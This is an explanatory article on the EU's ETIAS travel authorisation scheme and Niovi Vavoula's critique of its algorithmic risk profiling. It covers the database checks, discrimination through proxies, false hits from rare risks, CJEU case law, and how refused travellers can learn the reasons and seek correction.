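# Niovi Vavoula's critique of ETIAS screening rules and algorithmic risk profiling

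## What is ETIAS, and how will it screen travellers?

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is the EU's planned online travel authorisation for people who do not need a visa for a short stay in the Schengen Area, the European states that have dropped passport checks at their shared borders. It resembles the American ESTA. Nationals of 59 visa-exempt countries will have to apply before travelling to any of 30 European countries, according to the European Commission. Article 2 of the founding regulation limits the scheme to stays of up to 90 days in any 180. An application will cost €20, up from the €7 first planned, and an authorisation will last three years or until the passport expires, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

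The EU created ETIAS in September 2018 with *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240*, usually called the ETIAS Regulation. In July 2021 it amended this with *Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* so that ETIAS could query other EU databases. The system is meant to assess, before a person travels, whether their presence would pose a security risk, an "illegal immigration" risk or a high epidemic risk. An authorisation is a decision that no factual indications or reasonable grounds point to such a risk. The legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund points out in Verfassungsblog's *Frontex and 'Algorithmic Discretion' (Part I)* (2022) that visa-exempt visitors have so far faced no risk assessment before arrival.

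Niovi Vavoula, Associate Professor and Chair in Cyber Policy at the University of Luxembourg's law department, has criticised the plan in several publications, including the article *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at Schengen Borders* (2021), the book *Immigration and Privacy in the Law of the European Union* (2022), blog posts written with Christian Thönnes in 2023, and pieces from 2024 on the AI Act and on supervision. Vavoula also wrote the fullest account of the procedure, *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, with Alexandra Karaiskou, a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute. According to the accepted manuscript, they last checked their web sources on 23 January 2026, so the article describes the law roughly as it stood at the start of 2026.

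### What the applicant submits

Applicants fill in a form with their names (including surname at birth, aliases and artistic names), date and place of birth, sex, nationalities and passport details. They also give their address, level of education and type of job, and disclose criminal convictions, travel to war or conflict zones, and any past decision ordering them to leave a country. The amended rules cover convictions from the previ 25 years for terrorist offences and 15 years for the other offences in the Regulation's annex, according to a summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The system also records the applicant's IP address, which can reveal where the person was when applying.

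Applicants give no fingerprints or facial photograph. Karaiskou and Vavoula call this a "light" visa process, but add that applicants' answers will still reveal their national, ethnic and socio-economic background.

ETIAS then uses the form's data for two different kinds of check. Data matching uses names, dates and passport numbers to look for people whom an authority already has on file. Algorithmic profiling, which is meant to catch people no authority has on file, uses age, sex, nationality, residence, education and occupation. It predicts a person's risk from characteristics they share with a group, using statistical correlations in past data.

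### Matching against databases

For the data matching, ETIAS will send the applicant's details through the European Search Portal, a tool that queries several databases in parallel. Five of them are EU systems:

- the Entry/Exit System (EES), which logs when third-country nationals (people who are not citizens of an EU member state) enter and leave, and flags those who overstay
- the Visa Information System (VIS), which holds visa applications
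- the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds police and border alerts
- Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum applicants and irregular migrants
- ECRIS-TCN, an index of third-country nationals with criminal convictions in the EU

ETIAS will also search two Interpol databases and the data of Europol, the EU police agency. One Interpol database covers stolen and lost travel documents, and the other covers travel documents linked to Interpol notices on individuals.

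The 2021 amendments specify which of an applicant's answers are used to query each database. The VIS query includes names, date, place and country of birth, sex, nationalities and passport details. The EES query omits the place of birth and adds aliases, artistic names and "usual" names. The SIS query uses a still longer list, which includes the name of a parent or guardian if the applicant is a child. Because all of this is text, a match depends on how closely names, dates and document numbers agree. The legislators left the Commission to decide how close the agreement must be, through a delegated act (a piece of secondary legislation).

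A match, which the Regulation calls a hit, need not imply suspicion. SIS holds alerts on people wanted for arrest or barred from entry, but also on missing persons and people a court wants to hear from, and ETIAS is meant to support all of these alerts.

### The watchlist

ETIAS also has its own watchlist, created by Article 34 of the ETIAS Regulation. It names people whom authorities suspect of a terrorist or other serious offence, or think likely to commit one, even if they have not been convicted. Europol manages the list and enters information it has obtained itself, under the companion *Regulation (EU) 2018/1241 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), and member states enter their own information.

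Under Article 35, Europol or the member state must decide whether the information is "adequate, accurate and important enough" before adding anyone to the list. It must then estimate how much the entry would increase the share of applications that need manual processing, using a tool that eu-LISA, the EU agency that builds and runs these databases, has to supply. This estimate concerns workload rather than the person listed. An entry with little more than a common surname could presumably send many strangers' applications to manual review.

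Europol or the member state must also check whether SIS already holds an alert corresponding to the data. If it does, the data stay off the watchlist. If the data would justify a new SIS alert, entering that alert takes priority. Although this is not stated in the Regulation, the watchlist will therefore mostly hold people about whom an authority has some information, but not enough or not the right kind for an ordinary alert. Whoever enters the data is responsible for their accuracy.

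### How a risk indicator is made

The other half of the screening uses an algorithm rather than a list of names. Article 33 defines the ETIAS screening rules as an algorithm that enables profiling by comparing each application with "specific risk indicators", which are combinations of traits that the authorities associate with a risk. Karaiskou and Vavoula give a simplified example. If border guards turned back a certain percentage of visa-exempt travellers of one age, gender and nationality in past years, the system treats the next applicant of the same description as equally likely to be turned back.

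Making an indicator starts with the Commission, which defines the risks in a delegated act. Article 33 tells it what evidence to use:

- EES statistics showing abnormal rates of overstaying and refusals of entry for a group of travellers
- ETIAS statistics showing abnormal rates of refused authorisations for a group
- correlations between answers on the application form and later overstaying or refusal of entry
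- evidence from a member state about specific security threats, or about abnormal overstaying and refusals in that state
- information on epidemics from member states, the EU's disease control agency and the World Health Organization

ETIAS refusals are among the evidence used to revise the screening rules, which in turn help to produce further refusals. Part of the statistical work will use the Common Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS), a store of anonymised data from the border and migration databases. It is not yet settled whether machine learning will be used to find patterns in that data, and the answer affects which parts of the AI Act apply.

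The Commission then specifies the risks in a second measure, an implementing act, and must review them at least every six months. It adopted both decisions on 23 November 2021. Neither the EES nor ETIAS was running then, so the Commission could not have used statistics from those systems. Of the listed evidence, only the material from member states and health bodies was available. The Commission could use the overstay figures, which are central to Article 33, only in later revisions.

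The ETIAS Central Unit, part of the EU border agency Frontex, then turns each specific risk into indicators using one or more of these traits: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education (primary, secondary, higher or none) and job group. The indicators must be targeted and proportionate. They may never be based solely on sex or age, and they may not use information revealing race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinion, disability, sexual orientation and several other characteristics. Critics doubt that this prohibition can prevent discrimination when the indicators can still use nationality and city of residence. The Central Unit must consult an ETIAS Screening Board, assess each indicator before using it and evaluate it afterwards.

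Musco Eklund observes that the Regulation does not specify how the traits are weighed against one another, and that the indicators, unlike the Commission's definitions of risk, do not appear in an accessible legislative act. Someone who reads the law can therefore learn which traits may count, but not which combinations will produce a hit.

### From the form to an official's desk

If an application matches no record, watchlist entry or screening rule, ETIAS issues the authorisation automatically, without an official looking at it. The Commission expects most applicants to have an answer within minutes. ETIAS automates more than the revised VIS, which will apply similar profiling to visa applications but will still send every file to a national authority.

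A hit leads to human review in two stages. The Central Unit first checks whether the applicant's data correspond to the record or risk indicator that triggered the hit. If they do, or if doubts remain, it opens manual processing and the file goes to an ETIAS National Unit, the member state authority that grants or refuses the authorisation. For a database hit, this will be the unit of the country that supplied the data, or the most recent data if several countries did. The 2021 amendments also require the Central Unit to report false hits periodically to the Commission and eu-LISA, but only those from database checks under Article 20(2). The duty does not cover false hits from the watchlist and the screening rules, which come under other paragraphs of the same article.

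The National Unit must refuse an application that matches certain SIS alerts. In every other case, including a hit from a screening rule, its staff must assess the risk themselves and decide. They may ask for more information or documents and, in exceptional cases, invite the applicant to an interview. Which? reports that processing can then take up to 14 days, or 30 with an interview.

A hypothetical applicant, Marta, shows how the two kinds of check differ. She is 24, holds the passport of a visa-exempt country, lives in its capital, left education after secondary school and works as a waitress. She wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Lisbon. Suppose that in past data, 8 in 100 travellers in their twenties with her nationality, city, schooling and type of job overstayed, against 2 in 100 visa-exempt travellers overall. Suppose also that the Commission has specified overstaying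 by this group as a risk, and the Central Unit has built an indicator from these five traits. The indicator meets the requirement not to rely solely on age or sex.

When Marta applies, the search portal returns nothing from SIS, the EES or the other databases, and she is not on the watchlist, but the screening rule produces a hit. An official at the Central Unit compares her form with the indicator and confirms that she is in her twenties and has the specified home city, schooling and type of job. Because she filled in the form truthfully, the hit is bound to survive this check. Verification can expose a mistaken identity when two people share a name, but with a profile it can only confirm that the applicant has the listed traits. A colleague of Marta's, whose form is the same except that it gives an age of 31, falls outside the profile and receives an authorisation within minutes.

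Marta's file is now with a National Unit. The official there has her answers and the hit, but no record of anything she has done. In the invented figures, 92 in 100 people like her went home on time. The official may ask for a return ticket or a letter from her employer, and must then decide whether she herself poses a risk. If the official refuses the authorisation, Marta will get an email giving a ground chosen from a fixed list.

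### When it will start

ETIAS has not yet screened any travellers. The EU Tourism Platform's *European Commission announces revised timeline for EES and ETIAS* (2025) records that in March 2025 home affairs ministers set the launch for the last quarter of 2026. Karaiskou and Vavoula still referred to a launch in mid-2026. In the summer of 2026, according to VisasNews' *ETIAS launch could be pushed back to 2027*, the Financial Times reported that the EU was preparing to postpone the launch until 2027. In July, the Commission told Which? only that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place".

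The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* (2026) reported that by August the official website no longer mentioned the last quarter of 2026 and said instead that a date would be announced several months ahead. Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the delay on 12 August. The most recent reports give no date either. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, thought a start before 2027 unlikely, as did Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, on 17 October.

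The delay stems from the EES, which became fully operational on 10 April 2026 and brought software faults and long queues at major crossings. According to Corry, the EU wants the EES completely stable before adding ETIAS. The Commission makes the formal decision after technical sign-off by eu-LISA, whose management board had a meeting scheduled for 17 to 19 November 2026 in Dublin, according to the immigration consultancy Newland Chase (2026).

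The requirement to hold an authorisation will take effect gradually after ETIAS launches. The Connexion describes a six-month transitional period, during which border guards would probably still admit people without one, followed by a six-month grace period for those entering for the first time since the launch. Meanwhile, the EES continues to record overstays and refusals of entry, so the later ETIAS launches, the more of the statistics required by Article 33 will exist when the Central Unit first applies its indicators to real applications.

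## Could the screening discriminate or flag the wrong people?

The EES is now collecting statistics about groups of travellers, and the screening rules will apply them to individuals. Karaiskou and Vavoula object to this step. Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of data, may show that travellers with certain traits overstayed more often, but it does not explain why. Some of these correlations are spurious, and the rest give only a probability, which holds only if travellers keep behaving as they did in the past.

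Someone who matches a profile therefore comes under suspicion for what other people did. Marta, the hypothetical waitress whose application matched a risk indicator, has never overstayed, but an official reviews her file because other people of her age, nationality, city, schooling and job did. To clear herself, she may have to send details about her private life, which Karaiskou and Vavoula count as a further interference with her rights. If the official still has doubts, the ETIAS Regulation as adopted (European Union, 2018) allows an authorisation with a flag, visible to border authorities but not to Marta, that recommends a closer check at the border.

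Karaiskou and Vavoula also argue that the permitted traits can combine into a proxy for a trait that nobody recorded. Their example is that nationality, age range, gender, city and occupation can together reveal social origin. The same could happen with ethnicity. If most members of a minority live in one city and work in a few trades, an indicator that combines the city with those trades will mainly select that minority, even though the form has no question about ethnic origin.

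They also warn of self-fulfilling prophecies, and Article 33 could lead to one because it counts past refusals as evidence of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of 10,000 applicants pose exactly the same risk. A screening rule sends everyone in one group to officials, who refuse 5% of them, while everyone in the other group gets authorisation automatically. The statistics will then show 500 refusals in the first group and none in the second, so the first group will look more dangerous. The 500 people refused never travel, so they cannot show that they would have gone home on time.

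Data from the EES could break this loop, because it records overstays by everyone who enters, flagged or not. If flagged travellers who receive an authorisation leave on time as often as anyone else, the Commission will have grounds to drop the risk at its six-monthly review. Whether it does so will depend largely on how it weighs refusals against overstays, which Article 33 does not specify.

### The British and New Zealand tools

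Karaiskou and Vavoula cite two government tools as precedents and write that both "were found to be discriminatory" before the governments halted them. There is less evidence for such findings than they imply.

The British "streaming tool" sorted visa applications into green, amber and red according to risk. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged it in the High Court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. JCWI's barristers set out the case in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). JCWI argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. It also argued that the tool was irrational because it created a feedback loop in which applicants of "suspect" nationalities were refused more often, and those refusals then justified keeping the nationalities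 on the list.

Government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Trendall (2020) reported in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* that the government backed down without a court decision, so no judge ruled on JCWI's arguments. The case is still a close parallel to ETIAS because the alleged feedback loop involved refusal rates.

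New Zealand's immigration agency spent 18 months piloting a model that used data such as age and gender to identify likely overstayers. The minister suspended it in April 2018 and insisted that it used neither race nor nationality, according to RNZ's *Immigration Minister puts controversial profiling programme on hold* (2018). Official documents later showed that one pilot had targeted Indian students and another had covered all nationalities, RNZ's *Immigration dumps controversial deportation analytical tool* (2018) reported. The agency scrapped the work but still denied that nationality was a criterion.

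The New Zealand model also had a different task, which was to help decide which deportation cases to pursue. Everyone it assessed was already eligible for deportation, according to StatsChat's *The Immigration NZ model* (2018). Most ETIAS applicants will have broken no rule, so the comparison is looser, but there is also less reason to suspect them. The same statistics blog accepts that a model could perhaps make better decisions than an individual immigration officer. This is a serious argument for ETIAS, because officials without an algorithm also generalise about nationality and class, and nobody can inspect or delete their hunches as they could a written indicator.

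### What the Regulation forbids

The ETIAS Regulation's main safeguard against discrimination is its ban on indicators based on information "revealing" race, ethnic or social origin, religion and other protected characteristics. How much the ban achieves depends on the word "revealing". Article 33 does not include race or religion among the traits an indicator may use, so a ban on only the direct use of protected characteristics would forbid something the ETIAS Central Unit could hardly do anyway. The ban has a practical effect only if it also covers combinations of permitted traits that indirectly reveal a person's origin. But that wider reading is hard to reconcile with the list of permitted traits, because level of education and job group come close to describing social origin on their own.

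In its review of the EU's rules on airline passenger data, the European Commission (2020) reasoned that authorities could not design criteria based on race or religion because they did not collect such data. But a person's address can serve as a proxy for religion, race or ethnic origin, as Christian Thönnes and Vavoula point out in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). The Commission's review also found that four member states had failed to write the ban on discriminatory criteria correctly into national law.

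Discrimination is harder for the critics to show when the trait is nationality. Article 33 permits nationality as a trait, and neither the ban on "revealing" information nor the rule against relying solely on sex or age mentions it. EU immigration law also routinely distinguishes by nationality. A traveller's passport determines whether they need a visa, and ETIAS applies only to nationals of certain countries. Karaiskou and Vavoula list nationality among the protected grounds, but unequal treatment of nationalities is not enough to make a border rule unlawful.

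That objection does not cover every use of an indicator. A visa requirement applies to all of a country's nationals under a published law, whereas an unpublished indicator can single out young waiters from one of its cities. Permission to distinguish by nationality also does not extend to distinguishing by ethnic origin, even when the distinction results from combining nationality with city. The discrimination argument is therefore stronger against combinations of traits than against nationality alone.

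### The ruling on airline passenger data

The EU's Court of Justice has already examined a similarly designed system. Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a police unit in each member state. The unit checks the data against databases and "pre-determined criteria", profiles intended to find suspects the police do not yet know. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether this system was compatible with fundamental rights (FRA, *CJEU Case C-817/19*, 2022).

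In its judgment of 21 June 2022, *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU (2022) upheld the Directive but interpreted it strictly. The campaign network behind EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) regretted that the Directive had survived. The Court set these conditions for the criteria:

- The word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court added that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match.
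- The ban on discrimination covers indirect discrimination. Neutrally worded criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
- The criteria must target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. They may take account of how someone prepares for and makes a journey.
- The criteria must include exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances.
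- The authorities must review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false matches.

The Court also noted, citing a Commission working document, that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people whom the automated checks identified. This figure combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it gives no error rate for profiling alone. Reviewers upheld matches for at most one in six of those people, and an upheld match does not mean that the person had committed an offence.

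The Court held that even this many errors did not make the system unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the system had already helped identify passengers who posed a risk. But the Court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on proper human checking afterwards. Thönnes and Vavoula complain that the Court never said how many false matches would be too many.

### How far the ruling reaches ETIAS

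In the second part of their Verfassungsblog article, Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that ETIAS meets these standards. They find no clear and precise rules for human review in the ETIAS Regulation, and they criticise the screening rules as opaque. They also fear that human review could add to the discrimination. An ETIAS National Unit may have long-standing prejudices against certain groups and may trust a hit more readily when it confirms them, a tendency known as selective adherence. They propose giving the Central Unit substantive criteria for judging risk and guidance against such bias. They also call for strong safeguards because the Central Unit belongs to Frontex, which they link to systematic human rights violations.

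The ruling concerned policing, while ETIAS is mainly an instrument of immigration control. Thönnes and Vavoula answer that ETIAS falls somewhere between the two because one of its stated purposes is to contribute to a high level of security. That is a fair reason to compare the systems, but not all of the Court's conditions apply equally well to ETIAS.

Of the Court's conditions, the one on indirect discrimination applies most readily to ETIAS. The Court derived it partly from the PNR Directive's statement that criteria may "in no circumstances" rest on protected characteristics, and Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation contains the same phrase. The Court also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds Frontex as an EU agency. The ruling therefore supports the wider reading of "revealing", under which the ban covers proxies for protected characteristics.

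The condition on exonerating circumstances has a similar basis, because the Court linked it to the requirement that criteria be proportionate, which Article 33 shares. ETIAS would have trouble meeting this condition, since the traits listed in Article 33 all describe who a person is rather than what they have done. If Marta had made four earlier trips and left on time each time, the EES would have a record of this, but travel history is not a listed trait, so only the official reviewing her file could take it into account.

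The limit on self-learning systems is less certain to apply. It depends on the word "pre-determined", which Article 33 does not use. A court could still infer a similar limit from the Central Unit's duty to define, assess and revise the indicators itself. Even if a limit applies, it might allow the Central Unit to use machine learning to find patterns that its staff then turn into fixed indicators. Thönnes and Vavoula call the exact scope of the prohibition debatable.

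The requirement of reasonable suspicion fits ETIAS worst, since overstaying and epidemic risks need not involve any crime. This does not necessarily help the system's defenders. The Court accepted a serious interference with privacy because the PNR Directive was aimed at terrorists and serious criminals. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, stresses in *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) that the ruling explicitly excludes ordinary crime. Profiling to prevent overstays therefore needs a different justification, which the ruling does not provide.

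### Why rare risks produce mostly false hits

Thönnes and Vavoula also criticize airline screening for a problem that they do not apply to ETIAS in these articles. The police are looking for very few offenders among hundreds of millions of passengers, so very high rates of false matches are almost mathematically certain. Judging a match only by how good the test seems, without considering how rare offenders are, is called the base rate fallacy.

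Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people apply for an authorisation and 1,000 of them pose a security risk. A screening rule flags 500 of those 1,000, along with 2% of the other 999,000 applicants, which is 19,980 people. Of the 20,480 people flagged, only 500, or about 2.4%, pose a risk. The rule misses the other 500 people who do.

The result changes if the rule is more selective or the risk is more common. The numbers in this table are also invented. In each row, the rule flags half of the people who pose a real risk.

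| Invented case, per 1,000,000 applicants | Real risks | Real risks flagged | Others flagged | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare risk, rule flags 2% of the others | 1,000 | 500 | 19,980 | 2.4% |
| Rare risk, rule flags 0.2% of the others | 1,000 | 500 | 1,998 | 20.0% |
| Common risk, rule flags 2% of the others | 20,000 | 10,000 | 19,600 | 33.8% |

The problem is therefore worst for terrorism and milder for overstaying, which is much more common, though two thirds of the hits in the last row are still wrong. A more selective rule helps a great deal when the risk is rare, but it is hard to see how age, schooling and job group could produce such a rule for terrorism.

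A defender of the screening can point out that the rule in the first row is still useful. Real risks are 24 times as common among the people it flags as among all applicants, and officials don't have to read 98% of the files. A hit also leads only to a review, not a refusal. These points are sound as long as reviewers remember that about 40 of every 41 flagged people are harmless. A reviewer who treats a hit as evidence of guilt will refuse many harmless people.

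Nobody yet knows how many people ETIAS will flag, rightly or wrongly. For comparison, automated screening flagged 0.59% of airline passengers in 2019, according to Commission statistics cited by the EDPB in a letter on the PNR Directive. The EDPS (2021), which supervises how EU bodies handle personal data, said that the ETIAS risk indicators should keep "to a minimum" the number of innocent people wrongly identified, but Article 33 of the ETIAS Regulation sets no maximum error rate.

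### Wrong records and unfair alerts

Data matching looks for known individuals, so it avoids judging people by their group, but its reliability depends on the records. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that found many errors in the VIS and SIS databases, including misspelled names, wrong entries for sex or nationality, and birth dates invented when the real ones were unknown. In Eurodac, the asylum database, staff cannot change a file's registration number. If they make a mistake, they must register the person again, which leaves two records and can produce two hits, one of them wrong. Courts have overturned decisions that relied on incorrect Eurodac records.

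Some records are accurate but unfair. Police can use SIS to request discreet or specific checks on a person, and some member states entered such alerts in large numbers after terrorist attacks. A hit on one of these will look as serious as a hit on an alert from a more careful country. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU required that entries in the databases used for airline screening rest on objective and non-discriminatory factors. Entering alerts in bulk is hard to reconcile with that standard.

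Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a 2019 study for the European Parliament by Rasmus Wandall, Dan Suter and Gabriella Ivan-Cucu on how some governments misuse Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad. ETIAS will check applicants against travel documents linked to these notices, so a dissident could lose the chance to reach Europe and ask for asylum. Karaiskou and Vavoula also write that Europol has used data it classed as unconfirmed under its own methods, but the manuscript marks the link to their source as dead.

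Human review can correct some of these errors, but the ETIAS Regulation limits what a National Unit may do. Under the text adopted in 2018, the unit must refuse an application if the applicant is subject to certain SIS alerts or if another member state consulted about the hit gives a negative opinion. One country's low threshold for suspicion can therefore block an application that another country would have approved, although a state may still grant a limited authorisation in exceptional cases. The unit may depart from a negative Europol opinion but must justify doing so.

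In their discussion of data quality, Karaiskou and Vavoula name the ETIAS watchlist as a source for matching but do not criticise it separately. The Regulation gives some reason for concern. An entry may consist of only an IP address, which many people can share in a hotel or an office. Europol and the member states must check their entries at least once a year, but they have to withdraw one only if it is "proven" that the reasons for it no longer hold or that the data are out of date. New entries can also affect people who already have an authorisation, because ETIAS will compare each one with existing authorisations. A National Unit must then assess any match and revoke the authorisation if it finds that the traveller no longer meets the conditions.

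## Can a refused traveller find out why and have the decision corrected?

A wrong record or an unfair profile does most of its harm when an official refuses the traveller because of it. The ETIAS Regulation has a safeguard at this point, which is the best answer to the charge that ETIAS judges people by statistics. Under Article 26(6), an ETIAS National Unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of a screening-rule hit, and must individually assess the security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks in all cases. ETIAS automates only favourable decisions, so if Marta, the hypothetical waitress, receives a refusal, a named official will have signed it.

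In an April 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, Karaiskou and Vavoula say they think the safeguard is weaker than it looks. Article 26(6) requires an individual assessment but does not require officials to base it on facts about the applicant or on standard criteria. They expect superficial reviews and repetitive refusals. They argue that even a careful official may rely on the hit and overlook evidence against it, especially when the hit confirms a prejudice.

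The evidence for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants did follow advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not appear among the civil servants in the last experiment, which took place soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody has tested ETIAS officials, but the bias is a plausible risk, and awareness of it may help.

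The complaint about facts also needs qualifying. An authorisation means that no factual indications point to a risk, so an official who refuses one because of a risk ought to have such indications. But the Regulation leaves unclear whether a group's record counts as a factual indication about one of its members. If it does, the official could refuse Marta because of the same overstay figures that produced the hit, and the assessment would add nothing. The duty to assess her individually suggests that it does not count. No ETIAS refusal has yet come before a court.

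### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A parallel law, the EUDPR, does the same for EU bodies such as Frontex. *When is a decision automated* shows that the word "solely" matters a great deal, because an official's signature might seem to take a decision outside the rule.

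Gugliotta and Elbi (2024), in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, argue that a human signature should not be enough to take a decision outside the restriction, which they read as covering decisions with meaningless human involvement as well as those with none. They warn that ETIAS could unintentionally end up producing such decisions as caseworkers gradually stop questioning its recommendations. Gugliotta worked in the Commission's migration and home affairs department when the article appeared, so the concern is not limited to outside critics.

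The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), where it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Mike (2026) writes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the ruling also settled that the GDPR prohibits automated decisions in principle, subject to exceptions. One exception lets EU law authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, but the ETIAS Regulation can hardly authorise decisions that its own Article 26(6) forbids.

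How the argument applies to ETIAS will depend on how often National Units refuse the applicants whom the screening rules flag. If they refused nearly all of them, a court could reasonably find that the hit was the real decision, and the refusals would probably breach both the GDPR and Article 26(6). If they refused one in twenty, it would be hard to call their review meaningless.

### What the refusal notice contains

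Marta would receive the refusal by email, on a form set out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022). The official ticks at least one ground from a fixed list. Some grounds are concrete, such as missing an interview, failing to answer a request for information within ten days, or using a passport that SIS lists as lost or stolen. Others only name a type of risk: "security risk", "illegal immigration risk" and "high epidemic risk". A refusal that follows a screening-rule hit will normally fall under one of these three.

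The form has a box below the grounds headed "Statement of relevant facts and additional reasoning underlying the decision". The software will not generate the notice until the official has completed this box. The form then sets out the right to appeal and the applicant's data protection rights, with contact details for Frontex's data protection officer, the EDPS and the national data protection authority.

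The form has no line about profiling, and the decision that created it does not require the official to mention a screening rule in the box. Travellers are unlikely to learn about profiling beforehand either. Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that Article 71 of the ETIAS Regulation lists at least 18 items of information for the public, none of which concerns profiling or automated decisions. The public will learn only that ETIAS checks applications against European and international databases.

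They conclude that a refused applicant will not know that profiling was involved. This is slightly too strong, because an official is free to mention it and a request for access to the file might reveal it. But neither is guaranteed, and someone who has never heard of the screening rules is unlikely to request the file. People whom a unit refuses because of their answers about convictions, travel to war zones or past removal orders face the same uncertainty, unless the official explains in the box why an answer counted against them.

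Language is another obstacle. The software produces the notice only in official EU languages, so a Japanese applicant will have to read the reasons in a foreign language. The separate information about how to appeal, however, must be in an official language of the applicant's own country.

### What the Court of Justice requires

Article 38 of the ETIAS Regulation requires a refusal notice to state grounds "enabling the applicant to lodge an appeal". EU case law partly clarifies this phrase. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (C-225/19 and C-226/19), decided in 2020, the Netherlands had refused two people visas after other member states objected. The standard form gave only a general ground, a threat to public policy, internal security or public health. The Court held that the authorities had to give the essence of the reasons as well as a ground from a fixed list.

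This precedent fits ETIAS closely because it concerns short visits, a standard form and refusals based on risk. It also rests on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU Charter, which protects people of any nationality when authorities apply EU law to them. If an authority ticked "illegal immigration risk" on the notice and only repeated the phrase in the box, the notice would almost certainly fail the test.

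*Ligue des droits humains*, the ruling on airline passenger data, covers what a person can learn about the algorithm. Under paragraph 210, the authorities must enable the person to understand how the assessment criteria and the programs applying them work, so that the person can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at this administrative stage. If the case goes to court, paragraph 211 requires that the judge be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where State security is at stake.

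Karaiskou and Vavoula derive three duties from these paragraphs. The authority must tell people that it has processed their data automatically, explain the result in their case, and disclose the reasoning of the official who reviewed it. The Court did not state these duties explicitly, but the first follows almost inevitably, since nobody can understand how criteria work without knowing that they exist. The second is the most contestable, because paragraph 210 is about how the criteria and programs work in general. The third is close to what *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* already requires.

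A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) from February 2025, gives this weakest point some support. A mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it had to show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on each side.

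The judgment strengthens the critics' argument, but mostly by analogy. The right to this explanation applies only to automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, so an ETIAS applicant can rely on it directly only if a court accepts that the hit, rather than the official, determined the outcome. Legislators may also restrict GDPR rights to protect public security. Still, the Court has now twice treated secrecy as a reason to put the material before a judge rather than a reason to give the person no explanation.

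### How much secrecy does the screening need?

The authorities will keep the risk indicators confidential because publishing them could help people manipulate the system, as Karaiskou and Vavoula acknowledge. The concern is justified because applicants type in their own job, schooling and city of residence, and an official cannot easily check all of these. If Marta knew that waitresses in their twenties from her city triggered a hit, she could call herself a receptionist. She could not so easily lie about her age, sex or nationality, which are in her passport.

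This justifies keeping the exact combinations secret, but not hiding from Marta that a profile played a part. The law that creates the screening rules is already public, and most applicants will get an answer within minutes, so one who waits for days can guess that something produced a hit. Confirming that a profile produced it, and that the suspected risk was overstaying, would tell a dishonest applicant little about which answer to change.

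Refused applicants could work out the risk indicators by comparing their refusals, and a determined group might do so by submitting many applications with small differences. Detailed explanations would make this easier. The danger is greater for terrorism than for overstaying, which suggests that the authorities should adjust how much they disclose to the type of risk. Karaiskou and Vavoula take a similar view of evidence in court. They would let a state withhold it where the profiling concerns terrorism, and so may involve national security, but not for broader public security concerns.

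They fear that some governments will go further and treat all of ETIAS as a security tool, which would make applicants' access to evidence vary by country. They argue that ETIAS is primarily an instrument of administrative law because its legal basis is the EU's powers over external border checks and border management.

### Asking for a correction

Under Article 64 of the ETIAS Regulation, a traveller who suspects an error in their data can ask the ETIAS Central Unit, or the National Unit responsible for their application, to correct or erase the data. The unit must reply within 30 days. If the data are wrong or were recorded unlawfully, it must correct or erase them without delay. If it disagrees, it must explain why in a written decision and tell the traveller how to challenge that decision.

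Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the single EU contact point, which is new for the EU's migration databases. It spares people from working out which country to approach and could allow the mistakes applicants will make when filling in the form themselves to be corrected quickly.

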